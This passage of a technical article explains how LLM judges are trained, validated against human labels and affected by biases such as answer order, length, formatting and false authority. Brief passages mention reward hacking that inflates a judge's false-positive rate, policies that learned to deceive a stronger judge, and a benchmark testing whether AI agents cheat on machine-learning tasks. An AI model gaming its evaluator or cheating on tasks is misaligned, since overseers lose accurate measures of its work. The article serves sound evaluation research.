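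The pairs a router is used on may differ from those it was trained on. For Qwen3-4B, judging with reasoning took 3.4 times as many tokens as judging without it on a set of safety prompts, but 11.2 times as many on a set of general instructions, so a router tuned on the first set could far exceed its token budget on the second. Zhang and colleagues address this by giving extra weight in training to pairs that the router handles badly or that use the most tokens. When they moved a router from pairs that needed few tokens to pairs that needed more, weighting by token use kept it within budget but lowered its accuracy. They left out the token weighting in their main benchmark tests.

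The new router beat the best of three earlier routers by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, which suggests that having a router matters more than its exact design. A developer who already knows which prompts involve maths or code could start by turning on reasoning for those.

### How developers train a reasoning judge

General reasoning models learn to reason mostly by solving problems, and that skill only partly carries over to judging. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta compared Llama-3.3-70B with a version trained to imitate 800,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model. This training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 85.4% to 86.9% but lowered the share of JudgeBench response pairs judged correctly in both orders from 48.6% to 46.0%. This is one reason to train a model specifically to judge.

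The developer first collects pairs of answers, with labels showing which answer in each pair is better. People or a stronger model can supply the labels. For maths, a program can produce them. The developer samples many solutions to a problem with a known answer, uses the program to check them, and pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. During training, the judge receives the problem and both solutions but not the known answer.

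The optional second step is to imitate a stronger judge. Zhou and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan had DeepSeek-R1 judge labelled answers, kept only the chains of thought that ended in the right verdict, and fine-tuned a smaller model on them. This gives the new judge a workable way of reasoning before reinforcement learning starts.

In the last step, the judge writes several chains of thought for the same pair, each ending in a verdict, and a program rewards the verdicts that match the label. With GRPO, the adjustment for each chain depends on how its reward R compares with the rest of the group:

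advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge produces eight verdicts and six match the label. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each reasoning chain that led to a matching verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and becomes more likely, while each of the other two gets −1.73 and becomes less likely.

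Labels make judging a verifiable task. A program can't determine whether an essay is good, but it can easily check whether a judge's choice of essay A matches a label of A. Developers can therefore train judges with the methods that worked for maths, without writing out what good reasoning about an essay looks like. However, the program only checks agreement with the label, which may itself be wrong.

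### Three ways of doing it

Three projects from 2025 used this approach with different data and rewards: J1, *JudgeLRM* and *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025).

| | J1 | JudgeLRM | Reward Reasoning Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Llama, 8B and 70B | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Qwen models that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, 7B and 32B |
| Training data | 22,000 synthetic pairs | Pairs scored by GPT-4, from a set of 100,000 | About 420,000 pairs from several sources |
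| Reward | 1 for the right verdict, 0 otherwise | Up to 4.2 points for format, ranking and scores | +1 for the right verdict, −1 otherwise |
| Defence against order effects | Both orders in training, with a reward for consistency in one version | An instruction in the prompt | An instruction in the prompt |

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 without human labels. For each of 17,000 prompts from real users, they had a model alter the instruction and answer the altered version, then used that answer as the worse answer to the original. The other 5,000 pairs were answers to maths problems, with a wrong solution as the worse answer.

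They also worked hardest on order effects. On a set of pairs in which one answer is correct, their 8-billion-parameter judge changed its verdict 36.8% of the time when they swapped the answers, even though it had seen both orders in training. When they rewarded the judge only if it was right in both orders, that rate fell to 28.7%, and the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%.

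A pointwise version did even better, ranking 53.8% of the pairs correctly and tying on 9.4%. It scored each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earned a reward when the better answer scored higher. At 70 billion parameters the advantage was smaller, 65.0% against 61.2%, and on JudgeBench there was none. This is a further reason to prefer pointwise scores for a small judge. It also shows that a developer can train a pointwise judge without collecting any scores from people.

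*JudgeLRM* has the most elaborate reward. Its judge scores both answers from 1 to 10. It earns 1 point for the correct format and 2 for ranking the answers as GPT-4 did, but loses 1.5 for ranking them differently. It can earn up to 1 more for scores close to GPT-4's, and another 0.2 if it ranks the answers the same way and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. If GPT-4 gave the answers 8 and 5, a judge that gives them 8 and 4 earns 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, while one that gives them 5 and 8 earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

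The extra terms seem to have helped. On PandaLM, a test with human labels, the 7-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 75.1 with the full reward and 70.4 without the terms for closeness and gap. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning lowered the score to 71.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same source of labels gave 68.0. The advantage over fine-tuning was greatest where judging took the most reasoning. It was about 4.5 points for prompts on entertainment and media, where 29% of the pairs needed reasoning, and zero for office work, where 7% needed it. This pattern is suggestive at best, because there were only five categories.

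*Reward Reasoning Model* provides the best test of whether the reasoning or the training data makes the difference. Its researchers also trained judges on the same data, from the same starting models, to give a verdict without any reasoning. The figures are accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent:

| Category | 7B, no reasoning | 7B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
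| Chat | 86.0 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 94.7 |
| Hard chat | 69.7 | 70.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Safety | 85.5 | 80.7 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Maths and code | 79.5 | 90.0 | 90.9 | 98.3 |
| Overall | 80.2 | 82.2 | 90.4 | 91.2 |

Nearly all the benefit of reasoning is in maths and code, and the larger judge does worse on hard chat when it reasons. An untrained Qwen3-4B, by contrast, gained almost 19 points on hard chat from reasoning. Training may teach a judge much of what it would otherwise have to work out in each chain of thought. A developer who has plenty of good labels and grades mostly chat should therefore also train a non-reasoning judge, and compare the two before using reasoning for every verdict.

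The reasoning judge's labels also worked as training data. Training Qwen2.5-7B on them raised its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 18.3 to 55.4. Training it on GPT-4o's labels raised the score to 51.9, although the two scores' margins of error overlap.

### Comparing the published scores

The main results for the three projects, with DeepSeek-R1 for comparison, all date from 2025:

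| Judge | Date of result | RewardBench | JudgeBench, right in both orders | PandaLM, agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 70B | July 2025 | 93.3% | 60.0% | – |
| Reward Reasoning Model, 32B | May 2025 | 91.2% | – | 78.8% |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | 2025 | – | – | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 90.6% or 84.9% | 68.9% | 78.7% |

Whitehouse and colleagues report the first of DeepSeek-R1's two RewardBench scores, and *Reward Reasoning Model* reports the second. The scores differ by almost six points, which is more than the gap between J1 and Reward Reasoning Model, so the table can't show which of those two models is better. J1's score is also somewhat inflated, because its developers used RewardBench to decide which version of the model to keep.

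JudgeBench is a harder test for J1, which chose the better answer in both orders on 60% of pairs. A judge that guessed separately each time would do so on 25%. DeepSeek-R1 scored nearly nine points higher than J1 without any special training as a judge. Whitehouse and colleagues used 350 pairs, so the margin of error is about five points either way. DeepSeek-R1's lead is probably real, but J1's lead of 3.4 points over an earlier judge trained on the same data could be chance. But DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and the main attraction of a trained judge is that it can come fairly close to a much larger model at a lower cost per verdict.

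### What a judge can't learn from its labels

A wrong label trains the judge towards the wrong verdict. In the earlier group of eight verdicts, six favoured the better answer. If the label named the worse one, the two mistaken verdicts would each get an advantage of +1.73 and the six correct ones would each get −0.58. The more often the judge is already right on such a pair, the more strongly training reinforces each mistaken verdict.

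Scattered labelling errors partly cancel out, so a judge can outdo the model that labelled its training data. The 7-billion-parameter judge in *JudgeLRM* was trained on GPT-4's labels, yet it agreed with people on 78.3% of the PandaLM test, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4 itself in an earlier study. But if the labelling model favours long answers, the new judge will learn to favour them too, and this bias will raise its score on a test with labels from the same source.

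Even correct labels may not cover everything a judge needs to assess. J1's synthetic pairs train a judge to notice wrong solutions and answers that don't follow the instruction. After training, the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with one correct answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on pairs labelled by people's preferences. A judge of writing style would need labels that reflect differences in style.

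Rewarding only the verdict also rewards lucky guesses as much as sound judgements. A wrong method rarely gives the right answer to a maths problem, but a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with critiques written by people and found that right verdicts came with flawed critiques at rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In one of their examples, the judge correctly preferred one of two answers about the French Revolution but called both factually correct, missing the errors in the worse one.

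An AI model made the comparisons, and the researchers had checked its method on only 49 examples, so the exact rates are uncertain. A critique can also be valid without matching the one a person wrote. Still, the finding suggests that a judge's written reasons may not reliably explain its scores.

Their remedy is to add a bonus when a right verdict comes with a critique that matches the human one:

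R = 1 + λ · m

Here m is 1 if the main points of the two critiques largely match and 0 if they don't, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The reward for a wrong verdict is 0, whatever its critique. On a held-out part of the same dataset, two models trained this way were more accurate than when they were rewarded only for the verdict. Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the reward for pairs without one.

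### Judge benchmarks in late 2026

The original RewardBench no longer separates strong judges well in maths and code, where the best had passed 98% by May 2025. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026), is harder and uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing those of other benchmarks. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues report that its scores correlate highly with how well a judge works in practice, both for picking the best of several answers and for reinforcement learning. That correlation is across many models and doesn't guarantee that any one judge is safe to train against, as shown by the policies that learned to deceive a stronger judge.

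Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page lists 1,824 items and results for 188 models, and marks the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning scores can still rise. The lab's *JudgeBench* page lists 350 items and results for 19 models.

The 2025 scores are more useful for deciding what to test than for picking the best judge in late 2026, because newer models have replaced all the ones compared here. A developer can run a few current models on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, with reasoning on and off, and compare their scores in the categories closest to the intended use. An overall score can mislead, since knowledge questions make up half of the 620 JudgeBench pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, and maths makes up only about a tenth of RewardBench 2.

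## Testing a judge against human labels before using it

A judge's score on a public benchmark only weakly predicts how well it will do on a developer's own task. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on three benchmarks with reasoning switched off. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench. A developer therefore has to test the judge on answers like the ones it will grade.

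The developer draws a sample of answers, has people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and measures how much the people agree with one another. The developer then compares the judge's verdicts with these labels, runs the judge several times on the same answers, and sets aside some labelled answers for a final test.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The sample should come from the same prompts and models that the judge will face in use. A random sample is representative, but it may contain too few bad answers to estimate how often the judge accepts them (its false-positive rate). If 10% of answers are bad, a sample of 100 has about ten bad ones. If the judge accepts two of those ten, its actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If it accepts 20 out of 100 bad answers, the margin of error shrinks to about 8 percentage points either way.

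The developer can keep drawing answers at random until there are enough bad ones. Adding answers that the judge has already rejected would make the judge look better at catching bad answers than it is.

At least two people should label the same answers independently. On subjective tasks, chance-corrected agreement between people is only 0.3 to 0.6, according to a survey cited in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. If the labellers agree this little, the developer should clarify the criteria before testing the judge, because nobody can identify the judge's errors while the labellers disagree about the correct labels.

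### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers that get the same label from the judge and from people. Suppose 100 answers are divided like this:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 82 | 8 |
| Judge fails | 8 | 2 |

The judge agreed with the human labels on 84% of the answers, but it accepted eight of the ten bad ones. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed on 90%. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warned developers in October that a lenient judge looks accurate when most of the test answers are valid.

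Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two raters agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by luck alone. The judge and the people each pass 90% of the answers, so by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. So p_e is 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. The judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0.

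Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction by comparing disagreements:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. In this example alpha is about 0.12. Alpha is more useful than kappa when there are more than two labellers, when some labels are missing, or when the labels are scores. With scores, it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

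Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are good. A judge that accepts 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.77 if 60% of the answers are good, but 0.55 if 95% are. The developer should therefore also report the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad answers. The difference between these rates, 0.75 here, is called Youden's J and doesn't change with the share of good answers.

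Published comparisons of percentage agreement and kappa can mislead when only one of the two includes ties. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 84.9% of MT-Bench but had a kappa of only 0.51. As with the 2023 MT-Bench figures, ties probably explain much of the gap, because the percentage leaves them out and the kappa includes them. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, but even if chance alone produced 50% agreement, 84.9% would correspond to a kappa of about 0.70.

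### Repeating the same judgement

A judge may change its verdict when it sees the same answers again, because language models usually choose each token partly at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of closely matched answers, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. These reversals were concentrated in a few pairs. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate was over 20% for 8 of the 29 pairs. The order of the answers varied between runs, so these figures reflect both randomness and sensitivity to order.

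Developers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely token each time. This lowered the averages to 2.8% and 7.9%. Small differences in how the provider's computers process each request probably cause some of the remaining randomness.

Repeating the judgement and taking a majority vote also helps, but with diminishing returns. At the normal temperature, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about three runs, and reaching 95% took eleven. For the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took fifteen. To limit the number of runs, an evaluator can judge every pair three times and add more runs only where the verdicts differ.

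These were small judges working on deliberately close pairs. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran a stronger reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each of 50 pairs, at temperature zero with a small reasoning budget. The model gave the same verdict every time on 80% of the pairs, and the average flip rate was 6.4%. The overall winner was the same in all ten runs. A few repeats may therefore be enough to tell which of two models is better, but anyone acting on individual verdicts needs more.

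Running a judge repeatedly can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for self-consistency, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. A judge's reasons can also vary even when its verdicts are stable. In *The Stability Trap* (2026), judges checked whether text followed instructions, and their verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. On instructions that involved counting, the stability of their written reasoning fell as low as 19%, because the judges made up numbers. A developer who plans to use a judge's explanations has to test them separately.

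### Changing the prompt, the model or the layout

The wording of a judge's instructions can also change its verdicts. When *The Coin Flip Judge?* replaced one prompt with another that meant the same, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. A new version of the model can have a much larger effect. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day after a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge. The staff spent time establishing that the judge had changed and the answers had not got worse. Any change to the prompt or the model calls for a new test, so the labelled sample is worth keeping.

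A judge should also give the same score when only the look or phrasing of an answer changes. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built a free tool at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that makes such changes automatically. It adds blank lines or spaces, paraphrases the answer, or makes it longer or shorter, then checks whether the judge still gives the expected score. They tried it on four judges, with these average results:

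| Benchmark | Same answer repeated | Layout changed | Answer paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (student essays, scored 1–6) | 37.5% | 35–52.5% | 60% |
| HarmBench (harmful content, yes or no) | 68.2% | 50–61.7% | 71.7% |
| FORTRESS (security risks) | 83.3% | 72.5–82.5% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes do more harm than paraphrasing. This fits the first two benchmarks, but paraphrasing did much more harm on the third. The essay results show little about the effect of layout, because the judges did just as badly on unchanged essays. Each test used only about ten answers. The more dependable findings are that no judge was reliable across all the tests and that a six-point scale was harder to apply consistently than a yes-or-no question. A developer who runs these tests should always include unchanged answers for comparison.

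### Keeping a separate test set

Developers usually improve a judge by reading its mistakes and rewriting its prompt. After a few rounds, the prompt may suit the answers used for tuning better than it suits new ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. On the 15 repositories used for tuning, it reached 80% exact agreement with senior engineers. On the full set of 54, which included those 15, the same prompt reached 51.9%. If it still matched the engineers on 12 of the original 15, it matched them on only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

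Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the engineers had scored only the 15 directories. A second AI model, tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, supplied the labels for the rest. In some cases, an engineer might have agreed with the judge where that model did not. But the 51.9% may also be too favourable, because it was the best result of six rounds on the same 54 repositories.

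The developer should set some human-labelled answers aside at the start, tune the judge on the others, and use the reserved ones only for the final test. If the developer looks at the judge's mistakes on the reserved answers and then changes the prompt, those answers become tuning data. The reserved set must also be large enough that a single case has little effect on the result. Wahi held out 19 of 100 cases in the largest test, but only four to eight in some smaller ones, where a single case moved the result by 12 to 25 percentage points.

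The developer should also count the verdicts that the scoring program can't read. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes this in its definition of a reliable judge. In an early version of Wahi's system, an automatic rewrite deleted the rubric from the judge's prompt. The judge's output no longer contained any scores, so the program recorded a 3 for everything. Since most human scores were near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system chose the broken prompt as the best.

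### Correcting a pass rate

Once the developer knows how often the judge errs in each direction, it is possible to correct the pass rate it reports. Let θ be the true share of good answers, s the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate. The judge will report a pass rate of

p = θ · s + (1 − θ) · f

If 60% of answers are good and the judge accepts 95% of good and 20% of bad ones, it reports 0.57 + 0.08 = 65%. Solving the equation for θ gives the correction:

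θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Here (0.65 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) gives the true pass rate of 60%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. This judge overstates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below 80% and understates it above that. It also shrinks differences between models, so two that are truly 10 points apart appear 7.5 points apart.

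Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to attach a margin of error. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² · s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of answers judged, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers with human labels. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers and people have labelled another 100 bad and 100 good ones. Without the correction, the result is 65% with a margin of 3 points, which misses the true 60%. With it, the result is 60% with a margin of about 7 points. The wider margin is the honest one, because it includes the uncertainty about the judge.

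The same 200 labels could have measured the pass rate directly, without a judge. If people label 200 answers drawn at random and 60% are good, the margin of error is also about 7 points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked out when adding a judge gives a more precise result for the same number of labels. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited answers to grade. None of the seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. For a single measurement, a developer may therefore do as well with the human labels alone. A judge saves more labeling when the same labels can be reused for many later measurements, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same.

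### When the error rates change

Suppose the judge's false-positive rate rises from 20% to 50% while the true share of good answers stays at 60%. The judge now rates 77% of answers as good (0.57 + 0.20). The old correction gives (0.77 − 0.20)/0.75 = 76%, so the developer sees a false 16-point improvement. Reward hacking can raise the false-positive rate in this way. The judge's scores alone wouldn't reveal the problem, so the developer needs fresh human labels.

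A judge's error rates can also differ between models that were not trained against it. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions. The share of good answers it accepted exceeded the share of bad answers it accepted by 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Correcting a score for the judge's errors involves dividing by this difference, and dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, one comparison confidently ranked the worse model higher.

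Labelling a random sample of answers from every model avoids the problem and allows a steadier correction. The simplest form of this correction takes the human pass rate on the labelled sample, adds the judge's pass rate on all the answers, and subtracts the judge's pass rate on the sample. A refined version, PPI++, performed much better in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was weak. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the simple form gives wrong estimates if the labelled sample has a different share of good answers from the full set. A developer who has deliberately collected extra bad answers should therefore use the Rogan–Gladen formula, and one with a random sample from each model should prefer PPI++.

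### When failures are rare

Some judges look for rare, serious failures instead of measuring a pass rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are bad, and the judge flags all ten along with 1% of the good ones. It agrees with the correct labels 99% of the time, but only 10 of its roughly 110 flags are right. For the staff who review the flags, the important measure is precision, the share of flags that are right.

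Rohlfs and colleagues tested 21 MagicSchool judges that looked for faults such as unsafe advice or false claims. On 2,482 test cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 (0.6%) were correct. The researchers then rewrote many of the rubrics to require a clear failure, chose a model separately for each judge, and set most judges to flag an answer only if it failed in every one of several runs. The new versions raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct.

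A judge can raise fewer false alarms simply by flagging less, so the team also tested the judges on 570 examples of severe failures it had written, and they caught all of them. But some judges were tested on as few as 12 examples, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. The examples were also deliberately blatant, so the result doesn't show how many moderate failures the new judges miss.

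The improvement in precision is large enough to believe, but its exact size is uncertain because the team checked the first set of flags partly with fixed rules and the second entirely by hand. They also tuned and measured the judges on the same synthetic cases.

### Auditing the hard cases

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks, compared two judges with each other and used human labels on the hardest cases. Both choices are tempting when human labels are scarce. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 1,258 runs involved cheating. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

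People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. Prasad and colleagues had chosen mostly difficult runs, especially ones on which the judges disagreed. After they removed the unclear cases, 25 runs remained, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them (76%). The two judges had given the same verdict on 23 of the 25, and people disagreed with that verdict on five. Two judges can therefore make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't replace checking them against human labels.

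As Prasad and colleagues point out, the sample over-represents hard cases, so the 76% does not estimate the judges' accuracy over all the runs. To estimate that, a developer can label one random sample of the runs on which the judges agree and another of those on which they disagree, then weight each result by its group's share of all the runs. If a judge were right on 95% of the first group and 50% of the second, its overall accuracy would be 0.936 × 95% + 0.064 × 50%, or about 92%. With this weighting, the developer can still label extra runs where the judges are most likely to be wrong without distorting the overall estimate.

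## Biases that remain when the judge reasons

A bias is a consistent push on a judge's verdicts from something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, unlike an error made because the judge doesn't know a fact, such as the right date. Reasoning might reduce biases, because the judge may notice in its chain of thought that a long answer adds nothing new. Published results differ on how much it helps.

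To isolate a bias, researchers take pairs of answers with known labels, change one irrelevant feature and count how many right verdicts become wrong. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, did this for 12 biases in a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. For most of them, an AI model rewrote both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. The measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

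BSR = verdicts right before the change and wrong after it / verdicts right before the change

If a judge is right on 80 pairs and the change makes it wrong on 8 of them, its rate is 10%. These are the rates, in per cent, for five judges, of which the researchers count the first three as reasoning models:

| Judge | Worse answer moved first | Length | Formatting | Invented citations | False majority | All 12 biases |
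|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 9.1 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 25.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 20.9 | 31.0 | 26.9 |

The rates include some run-to-run variation. On the other hand, the researchers dropped rewritten pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human label. That removed pairs whose quality had changed, but also pairs on which Gemini showed the bias.

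### The order of the answers

The simplest test of order bias is to show the judge the same answer twice. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges this way, scoring each by the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. No score was larger than 0.04. But a judge can easily see that identical answers deserve a tie, so the result is weak evidence about order bias when the answers differ but are close in quality.

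JudgeBiasBench moves the better answer from first place to second. This detects only a preference for the first answer, because a judge that favours the second becomes more accurate after the move. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested for both preferences by putting the better answer always first and then always last. On one set of preference pairs, DeepSeek-R1 was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% when it came last.

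The researchers conclude that reasoning judges favour later answers. In their figures, DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built from the same base as DeepSeek-R1, has a much stronger preference. It was right 39% of the time with the answers in one order and 93% in the other. Averaged over four sets of pairs, the gap between orders was about 35 percentage points for V3 and 11 for R1. So reasoning seems to have weakened this bias in the DeepSeek models without removing it.

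### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, Soumik had answers expanded to about 2.8 times their length with no new content. Each judge's score was the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the small scores could be chance. When the shorter answer was instead truncated, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

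Formatting had a larger effect. When the judges compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, such as headings and bullet points, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favor of markdown and Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68. Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

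### Authority and majority opinion

An answer may cite an invented expert, or the prompt may claim that most people prefer it. Context can also matter in safety tests, where a judge may become more lenient if its verdict has consequences. Wang, Lou and colleagues added false claims in support of wrong answers and compared reasoning models with non-reasoning relatives. Averaging their results over four datasets of each type gives these losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

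| Judge | False majority, preference pairs | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 21 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 28 | 20 |

Both reasoning models resisted the false majority better than related models that don't reason, but GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason, lost only 7 points. Reasoning halved the effect of false authority in the DeepSeek models and increased it in the Llama models. False authority had almost no effect on preference pairs, and a false majority had very little effect on factual questions.

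Small differences in this study are weak evidence, because the Llama model trained on R1's reasoning scored from 37% to 57% on unaltered maths questions across the paper's four experiments.

### Text that looks like reasoning

Wang, Lou and colleagues also separated two answers with a short phrase suggesting that the writer had paused to reconsider. DeepSeek models then leaned further towards the second answer, perhaps because a conclusion usually follows such a phrase in their training data.

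*Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 17 models. It used several kinds of pausing phrase, and also added made-up arguments for the wrong answer after both answers. Pausing phrases lowered accuracy by 10 to 15 points on the most affected preference pairs and by 2 to 9 points on factual questions. The accuracy of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 79% to 65% on preference pairs. Brief endorsements of the wrong answer lowered accuracy more than long arguments for it did.

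Non-reasoning judges kept the same verdict after a pausing phrase about 10 percentage points more often than reasoning judges. With made-up arguments, reasoning judges did better on factual questions and worse on preference pairs. The wrong answer always came second in the tests with pausing phrases, so those results may partly reflect a preference for the last answer.

JudgeBiasBench tests a similar phrase, with different results. The phrase turned 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts wrong and 8.5% of o4-mini's, compared with 8.7% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 33.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

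### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Zhou, Huang and colleagues concluded that strong reasoning reduces bias, while Wang, Tang and colleagues found non-reasoning judges generally more robust. The results differ partly because the studies tested different models. In JudgeBiasBench, the reasoning judges are large, and most of the non-reasoning ones are small or old. The strongest non-reasoning judge, Kimi-K2-Instruct, had almost the same overall bias rate as o4-mini. Wang, Tang and colleagues compared models of similar size, including small ones that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Imitation may teach a small model to write long chains of thought without making it much better at checking them.

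The studies also count different changes of verdict. The bias sensitivity rate includes only changes from right to wrong, while Wang, Tang and colleagues' robustness rate counts every change, including improvements and random variation. Their judges ran at a temperature of 0.7, so a judge whose long reasoning varies from run to run will look less robust even if it has no bias.

Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so subtracting one from the other gives a better estimate of bias. Zhou, Huang and colleagues report both numbers over 4,504 cases:

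| Judge | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 444 | 222 | 222 |
| o4-mini | 476 | 273 | 203 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 437 | 340 | 97 |

By this measure, the non-reasoning Kimi-K2-Instruct did about as well as Claude and much better than the other two. JudgeBiasBench is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces bias.

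The type of task probably matters most. On a chemistry question, a reasoning judge can work out the answer and find that the invented expert is wrong. It has no such check when choosing between two decent pieces of advice, so an irrelevant cue can change its verdict. As with accuracy, a developer grading essays or advice should not count on reasoning to help.

### Preference for the judge's own or related models

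A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own model's answers higher than their quality warrants. Counting how often it picks its own answer isn't enough, because that answer may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, solved this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The bias for one answer is

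D = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

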